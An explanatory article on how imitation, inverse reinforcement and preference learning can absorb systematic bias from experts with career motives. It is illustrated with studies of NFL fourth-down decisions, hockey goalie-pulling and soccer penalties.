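# Learning from expert demonstrations when experts are biased by career incentives

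## What a learner assumes about the expert it copies

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from records of how experts perform it. Engineers use it when they cannot easily write the goal as a formula but can find people who do the task well, for example in driving, robotics or medical treatment. In preference learning, a closely related method, the system learns from people's judgements about which of two results is better. The demonstrator is the expert whose recorded choices the system learns from, and the task objective is what the system's designer wants achieved.

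Most methods in both families treat a demonstrator's departures from the best choice as random error. This assumption is doubtful for anyone whose job depends on how their decisions look to an employer or the public. Such a person may choose what is easiest to defend, and colleagues under the same pressure will tend to err in the same direction. Sports coaches are a good test case because the task objective (winning the game) is hardly in dispute and their choices are on public record.

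### One fourth down

In American football, a team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball ten yards, and earns four more if it succeeds. On fourth down, the coach has three options. The team can punt, which means kicking the ball to the other team, typically deep into that team's own half. It can attempt a field goal, a kick at the posts worth three points, but a miss gives the other team the ball. Or it can go for it, which means trying to gain the remaining yards. If it falls short, the other team takes over, usually in a better position than after a punt.

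In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) consider a fourth down at the 38-yard line with four yards to gain, where punting, kicking a field goal and going for it are all reasonable. A coach who ranks these options by how badly they can turn out punts. A coach with more tolerance for risk kicks the field goal, and one with still more goes for it.

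For simplicity, this example omits the field goal and uses invented numbers to compare punting and going for it by win probability, the estimated chance that a team wins from a given game situation. After a punt, the team's win probability is 0.50. Going for it succeeds half the time, and win probability is 0.62 after a success and 0.44 after a failure, for an average of 0.53. A coach who wants only to win should therefore go for it. Caution is not a reason to punt here, because the average already accounts for the chance of failure and its effect.

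Punting on fourth down may be better for the coach's job even when going for it gives the team a better chance of winning. If the team loses after a failed attempt, people will blame the attempt, whereas few would remember a punt. Even a sound attempt can start an argument, as Forness (2026) observed of one NFL coach in *Minnesota Vikings' key decision sparked controversy, but it was the right call*. In some economic models of reputation, such reactions make the conventional choice rational. David Romer studied the fourth-down decision in 2006.

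### Three ways to learn from choices

The training data records each coaching decision as a state *s* (score, clock, position of the ball, yards to gain) and the action *a* that the coach took. A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward is a number that scores an action in a state. The value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and playing well afterwards. If the only reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, value equals win probability.

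**Behavioural cloning** trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy, which means minimising

−Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over all recorded pairs. No measure of success enters the formula. If coaches in some situation punt 73 times in 100, the best-fitting policy punts with probability 0.73, whether or not punting wins games.

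This method's assumptions about the expert depend on how its predictions are used. Predicting what coaches do requires only enough data, but using the predictions to call plays makes sense only if the coaches' habits serve the task. This distinction reconciles two accounts that seem to conflict. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes the expert acts optimally, while Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that it needs no such assumption. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, stress that the method generally does not aim to outperform the expert, so a designer should not expect the copy to improve on its source.

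**Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) uses a demonstrator's behaviour to infer the reward function that the demonstrator seems to pursue. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use the inferred function to search by trial and error for the policy that earns the most reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe IRL as a shift from asking how an expert solves a task to asking why the expert acts that way.

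To get from actions back to rewards, IRL needs a behavioural model, a stated link between what people want and what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify three standard ones. The simplest has the demonstrator always take a best action. Another has the demonstrator maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, which loosely fits a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections to miss. The third, the Boltzmann-rational model, is the assumption that people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value:

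P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions *b*. A large β describes someone who nearly always takes the best option, and a β near zero someone who picks almost blindly. Training then looks for a reward whose implied probabilities make the recorded actions most likely.

All three models share the premise that the data are, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) puts it, "a log of decisions made by someone who knew what they were doing". A coach who punts to stay employed fits that description. But the designer also needs the expert to have been trying to do the task the learner is meant to learn, which the description leaves out.

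**Preference learning** fits a reward model to people's comparisons or ratings of alternatives. The usual link between reward and answer is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula for two options, with the scale β included in the reward *r*. Training fits *r* to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies as logistic regression on reward differences. Developers of language models often clone demonstrations first and then train on preferences, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes.

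The learner assumes that a single reward, plus noise, lies behind all the demonstrator's answers. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong assumption. It is open to doubt because people give these judgements under instructions and time pressure, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Hiring more labellers does not solve the problem either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on the sampling and on how the model combines the answers.

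### An objective in two parts

All three methods run into the same difficulty when the demonstrator wants something besides the task. Write the demonstrator's objective as

D(s, a) = T(s, a) + λ C(s, a)

Here T is the task reward and C is a career reward, the effect of the action on the demonstrator's job, pay or reputation. The coefficient λ sets how much C counts, and the second term, λC, is the career motive. At λ = 0 the demonstrator cares only about the task. The units of C are arbitrary, so only the product λC is meaningful.

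Winning also helps careers, so the part of C that rises and falls with T reinforces the task and does no harm. The distortion comes from the part of C that depends on how a choice looks.

In the fourth-down example, let C be −1 after a failed attempt and 0 otherwise, and let λ be 0.1. Half of all attempts fail, so the career term lowers the value of going for it by 0.05, from 0.53 to 0.48. Punting is still worth 0.50, so the coach punts, as would any coach with λ above 0.06.

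A blame weight describes the same preference. It is how many times more heavily a decision-maker counts a loss from an unconventional choice than an equal gain from it. Compared with punting, a successful attempt gains 0.12 of win probability and a failed one loses 0.06. With the career term, the decision-maker counts that loss as 0.16, which gives a blame weight of about 2.7. Any weight above 2 leads to a punt here.

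### Noise, low skill and another goal

A punt in this situation has several possible explanations, and the record looks the same under each. The coach may want only to win and know that going for it is better, but punt by mistake. The coach may want only to win but misjudge the odds. Or the coach may judge the odds correctly but have a second goal besides winning. In the table, each of these coaches follows a Boltzmann-rational choice rule with β = 50.

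| Coach | Believed chance that the attempt works | λ | Value of going for it minus value of punting, to the coach | How often the coach goes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 50% | 0 | +0.03 | 82% |
| Misjudges the odds | 22% | 0 | −0.02 | 27% |
| Competent, with a career motive | 50% | 0.1 | −0.02 | 27% |

Suppose the data come from coaches who make only random errors. In a sample of 100 choices, the share of attempts will probably be between 74% and 90%. In a sample of 10,000, it will almost certainly be within about a point of 82%. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals β times the difference in their values, a relation that Rawat and Rust derive with the scale set to one. If β is known, a larger sample therefore gives a closer estimate of the true difference, +0.03, even though nearly one choice in five was wrong.

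With career-minded coaches, the same calculation converges just as smoothly to −0.02, and each additional season makes the learner more certain that punting is better. This is systematic bias, meaning that the demonstrators err in the same direction, so averaging does not remove the error.

In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, each action's value includes a random component that the decision-maker knows and the outside observer does not, and this component averages zero for every action. A career motive is also hidden from the observer, but it differs statistically only in its average, which in the example is −0.05 for going for it and zero for punting.

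Some methods for cleaning up imperfect demonstrations make this worse. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review one that clones the data, then retrains with more weight on the actions to which the first clone gave high probability, on the assumption that rare actions are more likely to be noise. If the weights equal those probabilities, one round raises the share of attempts from 82% to about 95% when the errors are random, which is an improvement. On data from career-minded coaches, the same round lowers the share from 27% to about 12%, because it treats the minority of choices that would have won more games as noise.

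Lack of skill can produce either random errors or a systematic bias. If half the coaches put the chance of success at 22% and half at 78%, their mistakes largely offset each other, and attempts make up 63% of the pooled choices, so the majority is right. If all of them learned the same wrong figure from the same mentors, the bias is as systematic as a career motive, and the last two rows of the table show that a learner cannot tell the two apart from choices in this one situation. A correct estimate would, however, change the mind of a coach who had misjudged the odds, but not of a career-minded coach who had the right number all along.

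Economists sometimes get around this problem by making an assumption about the expert's goals and then inferring the expert's beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues that infers what professional tennis players believe about their own serves. The inference works because it is reasonable to assume that a server wants only to win the game. Whether a football coach deciding what to do on fourth down also wants only to win is in question.

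### Misspecification and coverage

Misspecification is a mismatch between how the learner assumes people choose and how they actually choose. Skalse and Abate think no realistic behavioural model will ever be entirely free of it, so the question is how much a given mismatch distorts the inferred reward. A model can fit behaviour well and still infer the wrong reward. Rawat and Rust show this with a deliberately trivial example, in which the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that people choose it. The model then reproduces people's behaviour perfectly, although the reward is not theirs. Similarly, if the fourth-down learner's model has no term for C, it can still match the 27% exactly by wrongly concluding that going for it lowers the chance of winning by two percentage points.

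A designer who distrusts the coaches' choices might instead have the learner work from results, by checking which plays led to wins. That plan depends on coverage, the extent to which the data contain the actions whose value the learner must estimate. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating action values from experience, is guaranteed to converge only if the data keep supplying every action in every state, as Rawat and Rust note. Similarly, a policy trained by behavioural cloning may have low error on the recorded choices and still fail in operation, according to *Physical AI* (2026), because it may reach situations that the demonstrations never included.

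An expert's career motive leaves fewer examples of the choices the designer needs to learn about. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the example, the coach goes for it about once in 400 such fourth downs. A thousand such fourth downs would then include only two or three attempts, too few to tell whether the play works half the time or a fifth of the time.

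## How far coaches depart from the choices that win games

To show that a choice is biased, an analyst needs to know what the alternative would have achieved. This is hard to find out on fourth down because coaches so rarely choose the alternative. The economist David Romer got around the problem in *Do Firms Maximize?* (2005) by using records of 732 games in the National Football League (NFL), the top American professional league. He was testing the assumption that competition forces firms to make the choices that serve their goals. Football should have been an easy case for that assumption, because coaches earned about $3 million a year on average, more than a fifth of the jobs changed hands each year, and the same decision came up in every game.

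### Putting a value on every yard line

Romer used only the first quarters of games from the 1998, 1999 and 2000 seasons, because points are a fair stand-in for the chance of winning at that stage. Near the end of a game, what a team needs depends on the score. A team that trails by two points with seconds left gains no more from a touchdown than from a field goal. Half-time causes a similar problem in the second quarter, because a team loses its field position at the break. Play carries over from the first quarter to the second, so the first quarter avoids this problem.

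A touchdown, scored by getting the ball over the opponent's goal line, is worth six points, and a short kick afterwards almost always adds a seventh. Most plays score nothing, and their value depends on where they leave the ball, so Romer began by estimating the value of each position. He distinguished 101 situations, consisting of a first down on each of the 99 yard lines and two kinds of kickoff. A kickoff is the long kick that starts a game and follows every score. Yard lines count from the nearer goal line, so a team's own 15 is 15 yards in front of the goal line it defends.

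The value V of a situation is the number of points by which the team with the ball will, on average, outscore its opponent from then on, if the two teams are equally good. Romer defined it through the situation that comes next:

V(now) = average of [P + B × V(next)]

Here P is the net number of points the team scores before the next situation. B is 1 if the same team still has the ball and −1 if the opponent has it, since what is good for one side is equally bad for the other. This method, called dynamic programming, splits a long sequence of events into single steps and values each step using the value of the next. Because each V depends on other Vs, the analyst starts by setting them all to zero, averages P + B × V(next) over all the times each situation occurred, puts the new values back into the formula and repeats until they stop changing. Romer used a regression that gives the same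 answer, on 11,112 first-quarter situations, and smoothed the results across neighbouring yard lines.

He estimates that a first down on a team's own 1-yard line is worth −1.6 points, because the opponent is more likely to score next. The value reaches zero at about the 15-yard line and then rises by roughly a point for every 18 yards. Receiving a kickoff is worth 0.6 points, and a team that scores must then kick off to its opponent, so a field goal is worth a net 2.4 points and a touchdown 6.4.

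Romer used these values to estimate the value of both options on fourth down. For kicking, he averaged the results of 2,560 punts and field-goal attempts. Over much of the field, a punt was worth about 2.1 points more than giving the opponent the ball at the same spot. Around the opponent's 33-yard line, the advantage of kicking shrank to 1.5 points, because a field goal is doubtful from there and a punt gains little ground.

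Going for it was harder to value because Romer's first-quarter data contained only 118 attempts, so he used 4,733 third-down plays instead. On third down a team needs the same yards against the same kind of defence as on fourth down, but it nearly always tries to gain them, so the sample is not limited to plays where coaches liked their chances. He calculated what each play would have been worth on fourth down. Away from the goal line, teams gained the yards they needed 64% of the time with one yard to go, 44% with five and 34% with ten.

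By this comparison, teams should go for it far more often than they customarily do. In its own half, a team should try whenever it needs less than about four yards. The limit rises to almost ten yards at the opponent's 33 and falls to four at the 21, and from the 5 a team should always try. In Romer's example, a team with three or four yards to go at the 50 succeeds about half the time, so each team is equally likely to end up with the ball near midfield. The attacking team also gains about six yards on average, which gives it an advantage. A punt gives neither team much advantage, because the opponent typically starts near its own 14, where having the ball is worth about zero.

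### What teams chose

Romer's estimates favoured kicking on 1,604 first-quarter fourth downs, and teams went for it on only 9 of them (0.6%). The estimates favoured going for it on another 1,068, but teams kicked on 959 of those (90%). In their own half, teams went for it on 7 of the 512 fourth downs where the estimates favoured doing so.

Random error cannot produce this pattern, because a coach who chose by coin toss would pick the worse option only half the time. Coaches must have wanted something besides winning or misjudged the odds, and either would be a systematic bias.

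The clearest single case is fourth and goal on the 2, where a team has one attempt left and the goal line is two yards away. A field goal from there is almost certain, and a try for a touchdown works about 45% of the time. In immediate points the options are nearly equal, at three for sure against a little under half a chance of seven. But a field goal leads to a kickoff, while a failed try leaves the opponent two yards from its own goal line. On Romer's curve, that position is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. If *p* is the chance of a touchdown, the two options tie when

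6.4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 2.4

which gives *p* = 18%. At the actual rate of 45%, trying is worth about 3.7 points, or 1.3 more than the field goal. Each point adds about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of winning, so kicking costs about 3 percentage points, a large amount for one play. Teams faced this decision nine times in the sample and kicked nine field goals. Nine cases are few, but the success rate would have to fall by more than half before the kick became the better choice.

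Romer gives two more cases with a wide margin. The last column of the table adds the blame weight at which a coach would value the two options equally. This weight equals the odds of success divided by the odds at which a coach who only wants to win would value the options equally.

| Fourth down | Success rate needed | Actual success rate | Win probability lost by kicking | What teams did | Blame weight for a tie |
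|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal to go, on the 2 | 18% | 45% | 3 points | Kicked 9 times out of 9 | 3.7 |
| Goal to go, on the 1 | 16% | 62% | 5 points | Kicked about half the time | 8.6 |
| One yard to go, opponent's 35 to 40 | 39% | 64% | 2.5 points | Kicked about half the time | 2.8 |

Romer calculates the last of these weights from win probabilities. The team has a 51% chance of winning after a punt, 57% after a successful attempt and 47% after a failed one. He concludes that a coach who is indifferent between punting and going for it must count losses in the chance of winning roughly three times as heavily as gains.

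The blame weights differ a lot between situations. If coaches who kick and go for it equally often are close to indifferent, their blame weight is near 3 in the middle of the opponent's half and near 9 on the 1-yard line. No single aversion to losses would fit both, so a learner that corrected the data with one fixed blame weight would correct too much in some situations and too little in others.

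Over a season the loss is modest, because coaches rarely face the choice. The average team made 0.66 mistaken kicks per first quarter and lost 0.35 points on each. Romer multiplied the first-quarter loss by four to estimate the loss over a whole game, about 2.1 percentage points of win probability, or one win every three seasons. The multiplication is rough, but coaches were almost as conservative in the other three quarters, when teams attempted a first down on 966 of the 3,555 fourth downs where his first-quarter values favoured it.

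### Objections to Romer's result

Romer tested whether the first few points do most to win a game, which could give a coach good reason to prefer three certain points to a gamble on seven. Actual final scores would mislead, because teams adjust their tactics to the score near the end, so he constructed artificial games. He grouped real games by how strongly bookmakers favoured one side, then added the half-time score of one game to that of another in the same group. In the resulting 26,718 games, three extra points raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points and seven raised it by 16.2. The second increase is 2.40 times the first, while seven is 2.33 times three, so a touchdown is worth slightly more than its points suggest.

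He also looked at 3,065 fourth downs from the second quarter onwards in which the team with the ball trailed by at least four points but still had a realistic chance of winning. A trailing team benefits from taking risks with points. Even though his first-quarter values don't account for this, they favored going for it on 1,147 of these downs, and teams did so on 596.

Private information is a more serious objection. Coaches know about things that Romer's averages leave out, such as a limping lineman or a strong wind, and this knowledge would justify some kicks that look wrong on average. But to justify 505 kicks out of 512, coaches would have to have known almost every time that an attempt was unusually unlikely to succeed. They would then have made their rare attempts when the chances were unusually good, and those attempts should have gone much better than average. Romer checked 1,338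 attempts from whole games, leaving out the last two minutes of each half, and the results almost exactly matched what third-down plays predicted. When he allowed for the score and the betting odds, the difference corresponded to a success rate one percentage point lower than predicted. The close match also supports his use of third downs to predict fourth-down results.

Romer found no detectable sign that a failed attempt lifts the other team, as coaches often say it does. Such a lift would make failure more harmful than the loss of field position alone. He examined what followed 636 very bad plays, such as failed attempts and lost balls, and 628 touchdowns. In both groups, the next three situations did not differ detectably from the normal values for those positions. Teams did slightly better than average right after suffering a very bad play.

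Good teams also spend more time near the opponent's goal line, which could inflate the estimated value of being there. When Romer dropped the third of games that had a strong favourite, his estimates changed by at most 0.08 points, except on a team's own 1- and 2-yard lines.

The most direct challenge came from *Estimating the Value of “Going For It” (When No One Does)* (2006), by Christopher Adams, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who obtained Romer's data. One of his three estimates of fourth-down success used actual attempts, statistically corrected because coaches choose when to try, and came within about two percentage points of the third-down rates. Another used 535 attempts he played out in the video game *Madden NFL 07*, where he could have teams go for it in situations that real coaches avoid. In his preferred version of that estimate, success rates were up to eight percentage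 points lower than on third down, but there were too few plays to distinguish that gap from chance.

Adams's third method, a game-theoretic model, contradicted Romer's result. A team that fails on third down can still punt, but a team that fails on fourth down gives up the ball on the spot. This changes which plays are worth calling, and the defence adjusts. Adams assumed that a successful pass gains 15 yards and a successful run gains exactly the yards needed. He used third-down data to infer how well each kind of play works against each kind of defence, and solved for the fourth-down equilibrium, the mix of plays at which neither side could gain by changing its own choices. In this equilibrium, fourth-down attempts deep in a team's own half usually fail, so coaches are right to punt there.

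The estimates behind that conclusion are hard to believe. They imply that a team with one yard to go would succeed only 21% to 31% of the time on its own 25, and never behind its own 20. Adams notes that actual third-down success hardly varies with field position, so the drop comes from how the model treats play-calling. With two yards to go near the opponent's goal line, the model's estimated success rate is 39% to 65%, far above the 18% needed to justify an attempt from the 2. Under the model, teams should also go for it more often than they do around midfield and close to the goal line. If Adams is right, roughly half of Romer's 1,068 cases, those in a team's own half, are in doubt, but the most serious errors remain.

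### Later estimates

Yam and Lopez (2019) used win probability to compare teams that kicked on fourth down with teams that went for it in similar situations, matching them on 17 variables including score, time and field position. Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, reports their estimate that a more aggressive strategy would have been worth about 0.4 wins per team per year.

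Lopez then found a flaw in that estimate. The league's play-by-play records round the distance a team needs, so "fourth and 1" covers everything from a few inches to almost two yards. Tracking data from the 2017 to 2019 seasons, which give the exact distance, show that on plays recorded as fourth and 1, teams that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards and teams that kicked needed 0.98. With inches to go, teams went for it about 70% of the time and succeeded on 79% of attempts. At the long end of the category, they went for it about 30% of the time and succeeded on 55%. The coaches who kicked had therefore faced worse odds than the coaches Yam and Lopez compared them with.

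Matching on the recorded variables had even made the comparison worse. A team that went for it despite an unfavorable score, time and field position usually had some other reason, often that it needed only inches. Among teams that seemed unlikely to go for it, those that did were more than half a yard closer to a first down than those that did not. Lopez repeated the original analysis on the newer seasons and estimated a gain of 0.35 wins a year with rounded distances and 0.22 with exact ones. The estimated gain per play fell from 3.8 to 2.2 percentage points of win probability (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.4). Coaches did have private information, and it accounted for about 40% of their apparent error.

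Romer's estimates are less exposed to this flaw, because teams try for the first down on third and 1 whether they need inches or nearly two yards. But if coaches kick mainly when fourth and 1 is really almost two yards, the average third-and-1 play overstates their chance of success. Rounding could shrink the estimated gain from going for it in short-yardage cases, but it could hardly reverse the result in a case such as fourth and goal on the 2, where the actual success rate is more than twice the rate that would justify going for it.

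Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, have some humility*, argue that analysts have been too confident about the best choice on a single play. Modern advice comes from models trained to predict the winner from the state of the game. The training data include 229,635 first-down plays from 2006 to 2021, but these come from only 4,101 games with a winner. Every play in a game shares the same result, so the data carry less information than that many independent plays would.

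To measure the resulting uncertainty, Brill and colleagues used the bootstrap, which imitates fresh data by resampling the existing data. They drew games at random with replacement, then drew sequences of plays within each game, and repeated this to get 101 alternative histories. They trained a full decision model on each history and counted how many of the 101 models gave the same best choice. If at least 83% did, they called the recommendation confident.

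Brill and colleagues give the example of a 2023 game in which the New England Patriots trailed by four points and faced fourth down with three yards to go, 17 yards from the goal line. Under a public model by the analyst Ben Baldwin, going for it added 3.6 percentage points to the chance of winning and counted as a strong recommendation. Brill and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.1 points, and the field goal came out ahead in 44 of every 100 of their models. A coach who kicks there has made no demonstrable mistake, so a learner has no reason to treat the kick as evidence of a career motive.

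Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, Brill and colleagues were confident about the right choice in 48% of cases and uncertain in 27%, with the rest in between. Among the confident cases, coaches chose correctly 91% of the time when they should have kicked and 49% when they should have gone for it. The imbalance Romer found therefore remains when only clear decisions are counted, though it is less extreme than in his sample, partly because attempts have become more common since 2014. Brill and colleagues also report that the success rate has not fallen as attempts have increased. This is further evidence against the idea that coaches had been going for it only when they knew they would succeed.

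Their method accounts for the uncertainty that comes from limited data, but not the chance that the model itself is wrong. For example, it uses rounded yardage, so Lopez's correction applies to it too. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) nonetheless describes nearly universal agreement among researchers that NFL teams have been too conservative on fourth down.

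The evidence on two-point attempts is thinner. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point or run a play from the 2-yard line for two. In *Decision Making in American Football*, Pelechrinis counted 9,021 touchdowns from 2009 to 2015 but only 460 two-point attempts. These succeeded 51% of the time, for an average of 1.02 points, against 0.98 for the kick. With so few attempts, the 0.04-point gap could easily be chance. In 2015 the league moved the kick farther back, and its success rate fell to 94%. The two-point play then earned about 0.11 points more than the kick, but that figure comes from only one season. His estimates for fourth downs also favour aggression, but they rest on an overall success rate of 78%, which is hard to reconcile with the third-down rates in Romer's data or the exact distances in Lopez's.

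### When hockey coaches pull the goalkeeper

An ice hockey coach whose team is behind may "pull the goalie", replacing the goalkeeper with an extra attacker and leaving the net empty. Beaudoin and Swartz (2010), in *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, found that National Hockey League (NHL) coaches in the 2007–08 season typically did this with one minute left when one goal behind, and with a minute and a half left when two behind.

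Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, worked out when the move is best with a model as simple as Romer's. From the 2015–16 season they took the chance that each team scores in any ten seconds. With both goalkeepers in place it is 0.65% for either team. With one pulled, it is 1.97% for the team with the extra attacker and 4.30% for its opponent. Let W(S, t) be the number of league points a team can expect when its lead is S goals, with *t* seconds left. The value of keeping the goalkeeper on for the next ten seconds is

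0.9870 W(S, t−10) + 0.0065 W(S+1, t−10) + 0.0065 W(S−1, t−10)

and the value of pulling the goalkeeper is

0.9373 W(S, t−10) + 0.0197 W(S+1, t−10) + 0.0430 W(S−1, t−10)

At the final whistle, W is 2 for a win, 0 for a loss, and about 1.5 for a tie, which leads to extra time. The calculation starts there and works backward ten seconds at a time, taking the larger of the two values at each step.

Replacing the goalkeeper with an extra attacker can help a team that is one goal behind with a minute left. At these rates, the team's chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out rises from just under 4% to about 10%. The opponent's chance of scoring next also rises, to about 22%, but losing by two goals is little worse than losing by one.

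In the model, a team one goal behind should pull the goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two behind with 13 minutes left. The exact times depend on the inputs. An earlier draft gave 5 minutes 40 seconds for a one-goal deficit because it used scoring rates that were too low. Michael Lopez, who wrote the yardage study, found the error. The conclusion that teams should pull the goalkeeper before the last minute is less sensitive to the inputs, since the extra attacker's scoring rate would have to be 60% lower for waiting that long to be about right.

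Asness and Brown estimate that the best strategy for pulling the goalkeeper gains a team about four league points over an 82-game season, but they compare it with never pulling the goalkeeper. Beaudoin and Swartz are a better guide to how much teams lose through coaches' actual practice. They built a simulator from every game of the 2007–08 season, with separate scoring rates for 25 combinations of players on the ice, and included penalties and home advantage. They simulated 150 million games for each test of a strategy in a particular situation.

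A visiting ice hockey team one goal behind with three minutes left earned 0.205 points on average if it followed the usual practice, and 0.253 if it pulled the goalkeeper at once and waited for an equaliser. Over a season, an average team earned 83.7 points with the usual practice, 84.7 if it pulled the goalkeeper in the last three minutes whenever it was behind, and 85.2 with a more aggressive plan. A gain of 1.5 points is small, but as in football it requires no extra resources and can decide a place in the standings.

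The studies disagree on how early teams should pull the goalie. For teams at full strength, Beaudoin and Swartz favour a time closer to three minutes before the end than six. Asness and Brown attribute the difference mainly to penalties. A team that waits may gain an extra skater through a penalty, and can then pull its goalie while it has that advantage. *A Modification to Pull the Goalie* adds the puck's position to the Asness and Brown model and recommends pulling the goalie three minutes earlier when play restarts near the opponent's goal. Every study that Asness and Brown review still finds that coaches wait too long. Coaches had begun to pull goalies earlier by 2018, according to infonews.ca's *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier*.

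### Caution or convention

Coaches kick when they should go for it, and keep a goalkeeper in when they should add an attacker. These errors look like caution, but a general dislike of risk doesn't fit the hockey evidence well. Nearly all coaches accept the risk of an empty net in the last minute, and avoid the same gamble only at unusual times.

In 2009, Patrick Roy, a former star goalkeeper, was coaching a junior hockey team in Quebec that was three goals behind with more than 12 minutes left. He pulled his goalkeeper while the opponents had two players off the ice. The opponents scored into the empty net, and angry callers to radio shows called the move stupid. In Beaudoin and Swartz's simulator, which uses NHL scoring rates, a plan like Roy's earned an average of 0.081 points from that position, against 0.066 for the usual practice. Junior games have more goals, which favours waiting longer,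 so the result does not show whether Roy's decision was right in that league.

Soccer goalkeepers usually dive to one side when facing a penalty kick, a close-range shot with only the goalkeeper to beat. Caution does not explain this choice. Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007) studied 286 penalties from professional leagues in Europe and South America and, as Pelechrinis reports, concluded that goalkeepers would do better to stay in the centre of the goal.

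To see how that could be true, suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in 100 kicks go to the middle and 35 to each side, and that a goalkeeper who picks the right spot saves 60% of kicks in the middle and 30% at the sides. Staying in the middle then saves 18 kicks in 100, and diving to one side saves 10 or 11. A penalty ends in a goal or no goal, so a goalkeeper can reduce the risk of a goal only by saving more often. Diving therefore cannot be the cautious choice here, though everyone expects a goalkeeper to dive.

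This finding is less secure than the one on fourth downs. Goalkeepers seldom stay in the middle, so the estimate of how often staying works is based on a small share of the 286 kicks. Kickers would also aim at the middle less if goalkeepers stayed there more often, until staying had no advantage left. When both sides play well, diving and staying should therefore save equally often, and a lasting advantage for staying would mean that goalkeepers stay too rarely. Whether such an advantage exists is disputed. Romer cites a 2002 study of penalty kicks by Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose that found no large departures from the best strategies.

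Coaches can also lean towards risk. Grund and Gürtler studied the Bundesliga, the top German soccer league, where coaches whose teams are behind send on additional attackers. A trailing team has reason to gamble, as in hockey, but whether the change helps depends on how much it raises each side's scoring. The habit is hard to explain if coaches simply dislike risk. In soccer, sending on an attacker is the expected response to being behind, and a coach who kept the same defenders on would have more to justify.

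Convention therefore explains more of these cases than caution does. But as Romer points out, copying alone doesn't explain why the custom in football became kicking rather than going for it. One possible explanation is that kicking was the right choice when offences were weaker, although a study from 1978 already found coaches too conservative.

What the career reward C should measure depends on whether coaches dislike risk or dislike departing from custom. If they dislike risk, C should fall as the spread of possible results widens, and a designer could apply the same correction in any sport. If they dislike departing from custom, C depends on what other coaches usually do in that situation, and the designer has to estimate the custom before correcting for it. A correction for caution would push an American football coach's choices in the right direction. The same correction would add more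 attackers to Bundesliga substitutions, even if coaches were already sending on too many.

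## How career incentives reward the conventional choice

A coach who dislikes risk and a coach who dislikes breaking with custom both treat a failed fourth-down attempt as worse than the lost field position alone would make it. The blame weight measures how much worse, whatever the reason. It can be calculated directly from Romer's figures for one situation in which teams kicked about half the time, so a typical coach was presumably close to indifferent between kicking and going for it.

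### How much blame it takes

The situation is fourth down with one yard to go, between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines. By Romer's win probabilities (51% after a punt, 57% after a successful attempt and 47% after a failed one), success gains 6 percentage points over punting and failure loses 4. Attempts succeed 64% of the time, so if a coach counts losses *w* times as heavily as gains, the two options tie when

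0.64 × 6 = *w* × 0.36 × 4

The left side is 3.84 and the right side is 1.44*w*, so *w* is about 2.7. Apart from rounding, this agrees with the earlier figures of 2.8 and roughly three.

Hating to lose does not explain why a coach would prefer to punt. Going for it gives the team about a 53.4% chance of winning, 2.4 percentage points more than punting. A game ends in a win or a loss, so even a coach who finds losing ten times as painful as winning is pleasant does best with the higher chance of winning. A coach who prefers to punt must care about something besides the result, such as how the team lost.

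Romer considers the required weight very large. It is large if it reflects a taste for gambles, but more plausible if it reflects a career calculation. Suppose people blame the coach's decision, and the coach's career suffers extra damage, only when an attempt fails and the team then loses the game, which happens 19% of the time (0.36 × 0.53). The extra damage cancels the 2.4-percentage-point advantage if it equals about an eighth (0.024/0.19) of the career difference between a win and an ordinary loss, meaning one that people attribute to the players or bad luck. The figure would be higher if successful attempts also earned the coach credit.

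### Employers who look only at results

The standard economic account of career motives comes from Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*. No contract in this model ties pay to results. Employers instead pay what they expect a manager to produce, and they learn about the manager's ability by watching performance. Each result combines ability, effort and luck, so employers revise their estimate by only part of any surprise:

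new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − expected result)

The fraction *k* equals *v*/(*v* + *n*), where *v* is the employer's uncertainty about ability, measured as a variance, and *n* is the variance due to luck. If *n* is four times *v* in the first season, *k* is 1/5. After ten seasons the employer knows the manager much better, so *v* is smaller and *k* has fallen to 1/15. A bad season therefore damages a newcomer's reputation three times as much as a veteran's.

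This kind of career motive does no harm on fourth down, because an employer who looks only at wins and losses gives the coach a reason to choose whatever wins most often. Going for it also doesn't make the result noticeably less predictable, since a game with a 53% chance of a win is about as uncertain as one with a 51% chance.

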